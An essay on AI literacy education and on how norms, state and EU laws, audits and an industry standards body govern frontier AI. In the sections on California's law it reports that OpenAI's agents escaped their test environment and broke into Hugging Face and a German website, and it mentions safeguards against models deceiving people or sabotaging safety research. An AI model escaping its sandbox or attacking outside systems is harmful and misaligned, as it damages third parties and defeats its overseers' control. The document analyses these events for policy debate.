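The OECD plans to test the media and AI literacy of 15-year-olds in 2029 through PISA, its international survey. Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy* explains that pupils will work in simulated online environments, including social media and generative AI tools. The Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER) will run the survey in more than 90 countries and economies. The framework for the new test, *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL) Assessment Framework* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026), is still a preliminary draft.

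A simulation can record what pupils do, which is better than asking them to rate their own literacy. But one round of PISA can't show which lessons caused a difference between two countries' results, and by 2029 pupils may be using very different systems from those of 2026.

### School programmes in the United States and China

President Trump signed an executive order on AI education in April 2025. It set up a White House task force and a national contest for students, directed the Department of Education to favour AI in its grants for training teachers, and encouraged partnerships with companies. The order does not require any school to teach AI, because states and local districts control what American schools teach.

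China has gone further, although its best-known rule applies only in Beijing. Since September 2025, the city's primary and secondary schools have had to give every pupil at least eight hours of AI lessons a year, either as a separate subject or within others such as science. The national education ministry aims to make AI education nearly universal in schools by 2030. It has told schools not to let primary pupils use open-ended generative AI tools by themselves.

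Unlike the American order, Beijing's rule guarantees that pupils spend time studying AI. But the number of lesson hours or contestants doesn't show whether pupils have become better at judging AI, let alone its severe risks.

### Whether AI literacy improves judgement

A course that merely makes people distrust AI can leave them worse off, because good judgement about AI involves accepting its right answers as well as rejecting its wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gets eight questions out of ten right. A pupil who believes every answer makes eight correct decisions. If a lesson makes her suspicious and she rejects five answers at random, she will make only five on average.

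Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged about 13 to 15 learned how chatbots generate text and why they make mistakes, then practised improving prompts and checking answers. Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The pupils didn't know that half of these prompts left out important information.

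| What pupils did | With workshop | Without workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

Pupils who attended the workshop were also better at telling when the chatbot's answers were wrong, and scored modestly higher on the problems. These results are encouraging for such a short lesson, and Beijing's eight hours a year would leave room for four of them. It is less clear whether the workshop made pupils more selective about prompts. They accepted fewer poor prompts, but this effect was not statistically distinguishable from the effect on good prompts, so they may have become a little warier of both.

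The study has other weaknesses. Clerc and colleagues had to assign whole classes by timetable rather than pupils at random. They also had to exclude 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. If those pupils were less motivated than the rest, excluding them would make the workshop look more effective than it was. Nobody tested whether the effect lasted beyond two days.

In a less encouraging trial, known here only through The Prompt Index's blog post *Why We Still Trust AI Too Much*, students followed ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations more than half the time. A short lesson on AI did not reduce this, and it led students to reject more of the correct recommendations. This second-hand summary deserves less weight than Clerc and colleagues' detailed report, but together they suggest that what pupils practise in a lesson matters.

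Research on adults is mixed too. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes experiments by Chiang and Yin in which teaching people about machine learning made them more likely to rely on a model when it performed well and to withhold trust when its output was uncertain or flawed. It also cites a study of medical AI in which people with more general digital literacy trusted the technology more, while those with more AI literacy trusted it less. Whether lower trust is an improvement depends on how good the medical system is.

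The clearest warning about overconfidence comes from a study led by Aalto University in Finland, in which people used ChatGPT to solve logic problems. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that participants scored three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their own scores by four points. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. A second study, of 452 people, found the same.

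The researchers compared people who already differed, so their result does not show that teaching AI literacy causes overconfidence. Aalto describes the more literate participants as those who "considered themselves" so, and people who think highly of themselves may overrate both their knowledge and their scores. But the finding is a good reason not to measure literacy by asking people to rate their own. Clerc and colleagues likewise found that pupils' own ratings did not reliably predict how they behaved. An employer that surveys its staff to show compliance with Article 4 could easily be measuring their confidence rather than their literacy.

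Raising people's scores on an AI literacy scale may not improve their judgement about risks either. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned about language models by playing the part of one in training. Their overall AI literacy score was 55.2, compared with 51.4 in the control group. The gains were in areas such as understanding data and AI concepts. The groups hardly differed in their scores for AI ethics or for recognising when AI is trying to persuade them.

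Tests of AI literacy can also miss what people have learned. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) followed small groups of trainees on a robotics course, including five from the US Navy. Their scores on quizzes about the course material rose significantly, but their scores on two general tests of AI literacy did not. The course may have been too narrow, the tests may have measured the wrong things, or there may have been too few trainees to detect an improvement.

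All these studies concern everyday use of AI, and none tested whether people became better at judging claims about catastrophic misuse or loss of control. A pupil who has learned to check a chatbot's science answers may also read a company's safety report more carefully, but these studies don't show that. She can look up the science answer, but she can't look up how dangerous future systems will be, because experts disagree about it.

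### Training officials, and who pays for it

Article 4 applies to public authorities that use AI systems, so many European civil servants should get some training. In the United States, a 2022 law requires the federal government to teach the officials who buy AI about how it works, its benefits, and its risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. These duties cover people who use or buy AI, but not the legislators who decide how to regulate it. Legislators rely on voluntary briefings and courses, such as the boot camp that Stanford HAI runs for congressional staff.

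AI developers pay for a lot of AI education. In July 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic promised $23 million for an academy run with the American Federation of Teachers, which aims to train 400,000 teachers in five years. The OECD and Commission framework got part of its funding from the Commission, but it also had ties to industry. Its project manager was CodeAI, a non-profit formerly called Code.org, whose donors have included Microsoft, Amazon and Google. An employee of the computer maker Lenovo took part until March 2025, and the framework's figures on how often European teenagers use AI come from a survey by Google.

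A company that sells chatbots has more interest in lessons on how to use them than in lessons on when not to, although the framework does cover the latter. Funding by developers probably isn't the main reason that schools neglect severe risks, because a partly public framework that received comments from thousands of people also left them out. Teachers may find it easier to agree on lessons about bias and false information, which pupils can already see for themselves.

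Funders concerned about catastrophic AI risks can also influence what governments learn about AI. Open Philanthropy, for example, has supported the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains fellows and places them in Congress and federal agencies. These fellows can give an office expertise it could not otherwise afford. But a legislator whose only adviser on AI came through one funder's programme would be in as bad a position as one who had heard only from companies. The Cambridge board did better by making rival experts argue in front of it.

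There is little evidence on whether any of this training improves officials' decisions, but a government could find out fairly cheaply. Courses for officials often have more applicants than places, so organisers could choose by lottery who goes first. After the first group's course, they could give both groups the same company safety reports, some with a serious flaw in the testing, and compare how many officials in each group found the flaws. The other reports should be sound, so that officials who object to everything don't get a perfect score.

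## Professional norms compared with law

People who prefer professional norms to law usually make four claims for them. Norms can be adopted quickly, without waiting for a legislature. Paul Berg's group asked for a moratorium in 1974, whereas Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA. The people who write norms also understand the technology, although expertise did not stop OpenAI from testing its agents in an environment they could escape from. Norms can cross borders, as the 1974 moratorium did, but He Jiankui, working in China, ignored the international statements on embryo editing. Finally, a profession can easily correct its mistakes. NIH relaxed its guidelines within four years as the evidence improved, though Anthropic used the same kind of freedom to drop its pledge to pause.

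### How journals' AI rules worked out

Scientific journals are a good test of how much it helps to make rules quickly. Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the major publishers were telling authors to disclose their use of AI. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined how authors responded. In January 2025, 70% of the 5,114 leading journals in the study had rules on AI, nearly all of which required disclosure. By October, almost 800 more journals required it.

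He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023. Only 76 of them, about one in a thousand, disclosed using AI for writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later. Even then, statistical signs of AI writing were about 40 times as common as disclosures.

They also found that AI writing grew equally fast in journals with and without rules. Despite the paper's title, this is weak evidence against the rules. Almost all the journals that require disclosure allow authors to use AI for writing and editing, so there is little reason to expect their rules to reduce that use.

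The disclosures are a fairer test of the rules. About two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with AI rules, close to the share of journals that have them. If the rules worked well, a larger share of the disclosures should have come from those journals. But 76 papers are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the comparison doesn't account for some journals publishing far more papers than others.

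The true disclosure rate is probably higher than one in a thousand. He and Bu counted disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements, but some journals ask for them just before the references or in a cover letter. They also didn't know when each journal adopted its rules, so some of the papers may have come out too early to be affected. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* puts disclosure at between 1% and 2% in the fields where researchers have measured it, which is still very low. The upward trend is encouraging, but Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, points out that the analysis doesn't show that the policies caused it.

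Stigma might explain the low rate, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026). In one study, readers rated manuscripts 0.32 points lower on a five-point quality scale when they learned that AI had helped. In a survey of 6,215 researchers, 85% wanted regulatory guidance. But 70% also called legal uncertainty the main barrier to adopting AI, so some may want rules that permit its use more than rules that restrict it.

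The journals' experience therefore supports the claim that self-regulation is fast but poorly carried out. A statute would not necessarily have done better. The statistical method estimates AI use across groups of papers and cannot prove that a particular author used a chatbot, so a public authority would have had as much trouble finding offenders as an editor did.

### What law adds

A law binds people who never agreed to it. The Cambridge ordinance of 1977, for example, applied to private laboratories that the NIH guidelines did not cover. Laws also let courts punish offenders, though sometimes only after the fact. A court in Shenzhen sent He Jiankui to prison when the twins whose embryos he had edited were already a year old.

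In a democracy, legislators answer to the public. Cambridge's residents could vote out the councillors who regulated recombinant DNA, whereas the organisers of the Asilomar conference chose the guests and the agenda.

Law can also remove the competitive disadvantage of taking precautions before rivals do. An Anthropic executive defended the end of the company's pledge to pause by pointing to rivals who were racing ahead, and a rule that also bound those rivals would have weakened that excuse. Senator Scott Wiener made a similar case for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. According to a press release on the California State Senate website, the law turns AI companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties "to establish a level playing field".

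### Two laboratories deciding whether to slow down

An example shows why the penalty for acting first matters so much. Two laboratories each decide whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. The points for each outcome stand for everything a laboratory cares about, including money, prestige and safety.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory slows** | Both get 3 | Laboratory gets 0, rival gets 4 |
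| **Laboratory races** | Laboratory gets 4, rival gets 0 | Both get 1 |

Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. In a version with two laboratories, if the rival slows, a laboratory gets 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is worth one point more whatever the rival does, so both laboratories race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed.

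Now suppose that a regulator fines any laboratory that races, and that the fine lowers its payoff by *F* points. Racing then yields 4 − *F* against a rival who slows and 1 − *F* against one who races, while slowing still yields 3 and 0. If *F* is greater than 1, slowing is the better choice in both cases. A laboratory that expects the fine to be enforced will then slow down even if it distrusts its rival completely.

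Regulators do not catch everyone. If they detect racing with probability *p*, the expected penalty is *pF*, and this must exceed 1. The fine must therefore be more than 2 points if the chance of detection is 50%, and more than 10 points if it is 10%. Finding more violations can be as useful as raising the fine.

The penalty can come from outside the courts, since NIH could withhold grants and engineers can resign. But it has to be large compared with what the laboratory gains by racing. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, while Martin reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars, over a million times as much. Bad publicity and repeated violations would add to the penalty, but the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about a frontier model.

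### What the example leaves out

Real laboratories make this choice repeatedly. Suppose each slows for as long as the other does, but races for ever once the other has broken the arrangement. A laboratory that races gains one point now (4 instead of 3) and loses two in every later round (1 instead of 3). If each round matters δ times as much to it as the one before, slowing is worthwhile when

2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … ≥ 1,

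which is true when δ is at least one-third. A norm can therefore hold without any regulator, provided that the laboratories notice cheating promptly and care enough about the future. Automated research threatens both conditions. It happens inside the company, where rivals cannot easily see it, and a laboratory that expects one lead to be decisive has little reason to care about later rounds.

The laboratories also share some of the danger. If each one that races adds an expected loss of *d* points to both, racing gains a laboratory one point but loses it *d*. Fear alone will make it slow down if *d* is greater than 1. But *d* includes only the laboratory's own losses and leaves out most of the harm to everyone else, which is a traditional reason for having laws. It also depends on the chief executive's beliefs, and someone who shares Yann LeCun's view of the risks would put *d* close to zero.

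Two laboratories may race even when neither wants to. Suppose both are so worried about accidents that racing alone is worth only 2 points instead of 4. Each now prefers to slow if the other does, but still prefers to race if the other races. If a laboratory thinks its rival will slow with probability *q*, it expects 3*q* points from slowing and 1 + *q* from racing, so it will slow only if *q* is above one-half. Each laboratory needs confidence that the other will slow, not the threat of a fine, and embedded evaluators or shared measurements of progress could provide that confidence without a statute.

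It is hard to tell which version is closer to the truth. OpenAI's complaint that its September pause had hurt its competitive position fits the original table. Anthropic's decision to delay pre-training without waiting for anyone else fits it less well, although a six-week delay may have done the company little harm. The table also leaves out the other companies in the race and the patients who might benefit from faster research. Still, it shows that an agreement needs a way to detect cheating and, unless both sides already prefer restraint, some consequence for it.

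### What frontier AI laws require

The United States has no federal law governing the development of frontier models, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains. An executive order of June 2026 only set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government access to models before release. Frontier developers do have legal duties in the European Union and in some American states:

| Law | Dates | Main duties | Outside evaluation or audit |
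|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Document general-purpose models; test the riskiest ones, reduce their risks and report serious incidents | Not required by the Act's text |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety policy and follow it; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Optional, but companies must disclose whether they used it |
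| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Publish a safety policy; report incidents within 72 hours | Optional, with the same duty to disclose |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Publish a safety policy | Compulsory |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares these laws with several other bills and voluntary schemes. It finds broad agreement that developers should assess risks, reduce them, and write and publish a safety policy. The laws differ more over which models and harms they cover. American legislators have concentrated on catastrophes, such as incidents that kill more than 50 or 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The EU also covers violations of rights and large-scale manipulation, and applies its rules to models trained with less computing power.

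The EU can impose much larger fines than California can. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine that large might outweigh the gain from racing, but the Commission has had this power for only a few months.

SB 53 reaches further into companies by requiring large developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including for automated AI research. But the reports go to officials, so the public still depends on those officials to understand them and act.

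### The attack that California's law missed

SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not have to report the attack, even though it seemed to be the sort of event the law was for. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty to report covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. At a legislative hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services confirmed that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

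The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face detected and announced it, and OpenAI then disclosed its part. So a norm of openness led to disclosure that the statute had not secured. But OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It gave outside investigators access to 18 days of events, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded, though an official with legal powers could have asked about both.

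California's attorney general has announced his own investigation. Ordinary law may also apply, since breaking into another company's computers can be a crime whether or not AI is involved. But a prosecutor would face the difficulty that nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

Wiener believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Eight members of Congress had told him the risks were hypothetical. They were wrong about the risk of agents escaping, but it is less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack. An auditor might have spotted the flaw in OpenAI's test environment, or checked the paperwork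 and missed it. Wiener, who was running for Congress when he made the claim, also had an interest in saying his bill would have worked.

### Delay, lobbying and borders

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 delayed California's AI policy by a year, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped it up by about two years. Even a successful bill takes time to have any effect. Illinois legislators approved compulsory audits in 2026, but the audits do not start until 2028, and an AI model can be out of date within months.

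Governments can move faster when they already have the necessary powers. CSIS notes that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to block foreign citizens' access to two of Anthropic's models. The measure was quick but blunt, because it restricted users by nationality rather than by what they wanted to do.

AI companies have also helped to weaken the rules. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that California's legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the changes made to meet opponents' concerns included removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. New York's legislators also dropped compulsory outside evaluation from the RAISE Act after fierce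 opposition.

Some lobbying gives legislators information they need, and sparing small companies from expensive paperwork is a reasonable aim. Removing audits of the largest developers is harder to justify in the public interest. Companies can also change their positions. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, including its cybersecurity protections during development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

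Laws stop at borders more abruptly than norms do. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, so a decision made in California can harm people who can't vote there. Technical thresholds also leave gaps in what laws cover. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), this threshold excluded DeepSeek's latest models at the time, although US government tests had found them much easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. State laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump created a task force to challenge them in court.

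There is little sign of enforcement so far. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Some legislators have gone back to asking for voluntary restraint. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September Wiener and colleagues from New York and Illinois urged the leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact. They had worked on frontier AI laws but evidently did not think those laws were enough for the present emergency.

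### Making a company keep its own policy

SB 53 combines self-governance with law. Each company decides what goes in its safety policy, and the state can fine it for breaking that policy or making misleading statements about its compliance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach as a way out of the evidence dilemma. Legislators can avoid setting detailed rules too early and use the companies' disclosures as evidence for better rules later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers compulsory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

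In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a model with a high cybersecurity risk without some safeguards that its own policy required. Fortune (2026) reports that these safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The claim was still only an allegation, but the group could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, whereas a year earlier it could have accused the company only of breaking a promise.

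The same law, SB 53, did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause less than two months after the law took effect. The company changed its policy rather than violating it, so it had no broken promise to answer for. Brookings observes that much of SB 53 writes into law what major companies already claim to do. The law can therefore expose a company that doesn't do what it claims and force a reluctant company to write a policy, but it does little to raise standards at companies that are already careful.

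Legislators could reduce this weakness without writing the whole policy. They could set a few minimum requirements, or make a company wait six months before loosening a safety threshold. With the delay, a company could still correct a bad rule but couldn't abandon a good one the week before a launch.

Officials also need enough expertise to check what companies tell them. One person who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which should help. But governments compete for these people with the companies they regulate, and another co-writer has joined Anthropic.

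### Licensing engineers and auditors

If AI engineers needed a licence to practise, as doctors do, their profession could take it away. An engineer whose manager told her to skip a safety test could answer that she would lose her licence if she approved the model. Refusing to work is usually a weak form of resistance because someone else can do the job, but in this case the manager could not simply give it to an unlicensed colleague. A statute would have to make the licence compulsory, but the profession could still write the standards and judge individual cases.

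The main difficulty with licensing AI engineers is deciding what they must know. Doctors have a large body of tested knowledge, while AI researchers still disagree about which safety tests are adequate. AI agents also write most of the code at companies like Anthropic, so licensing the people who write code would miss much of the work. It would make more sense to license the few people who approve large training runs and the internal use and release of models. Even then, an early licence might mostly certify that someone had learned methods that could soon be outdated.

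California has begun with auditors instead. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that set standards for who may audit AI systems. From January 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must register with the state. An auditor may not take on a client if a financial interest would compromise the auditor's objectivity. It also may not assign staff who were responsible for the same matter at the client within the previous year. Auditors can also apply for a government credential.

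Neither law requires an AI company to have an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that companies still have an incentive to get one, because an audit can help reduce their liability for harm. This may attract companies that are already careful but not those with the most to hide. Newsom later ordered officials to speed up parts of the scheme and consider placing accredited auditors inside frontier developers. If California made that compulsory, it would turn the voluntary pledge that Anthropic and OpenAI had just made into a legal duty.

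### A standards body paid for by the industry

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious combination in July 2026. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA's members fund it through fees and that it licenses people in the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it.

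Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes how an equivalent for AI would work:

1. The body would set benchmarks and classify any model that passed certain thresholds as "frontier". Less capable models, for example from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.
2. Developers would at first voluntarily submit frontier models for review up to 30 days before release.
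3. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangers such as hacking, biological threats and deception. It would update its tests regularly, perhaps every three months, and eventually keep some of them secret so that developers could not train for them.
4. Once the review had proved reliable, a model would have to pass it before anyone could deploy it in the United States. This could apply to foreign and open-weight models too.
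5. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that rivals including Sam Altman welcomed the idea. Within three days, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Hassabis hoped to have the body working before the end of the year.

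The proposal would keep some of the best features of professional norms, including speed, since experts could revise a test in three months while a legislature might need years. The coordinated slowdown would also address the two-laboratory problem, because no company would have to stop alone. Competitors who privately agree to hold back their products may break competition law, so it would be safer to make such an agreement through a body with federal backing.

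The body would, however, depend on the companies for most of its money and probably for many of its staff. Hassabis wants independent experts on its board, which would help, but knowing that the companies paid for the tests could still influence them. FINRA can discipline brokers because federal law generally requires them to join before they deal with the public, but during the voluntary stage an AI company could ignore a result it disliked or stop submitting models. Hassabis says compulsory review could follow quickly, but he gives no date, and the companies would have an incentive to argue that the tests were not yet ready.

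Dario Amodei would give a federal agency the power to block a model's release from the agency's first day. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his plan to the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft. This would deal better with an unwilling company, but a new agency might make bad decisions before it had reliable tests. As a compromise, Congress could set a date for review to become compulsory and leave the experts to improve the tests until then.

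A review before release would also come too late for some of the worst dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face included an unreleased model that OpenAI was still testing internally. Under Hassabis's timetable, OpenAI might not have submitted that model for review until after the attack. To prevent a similar incident, the body would need the right to inspect how a company tests and uses its models long before their release.
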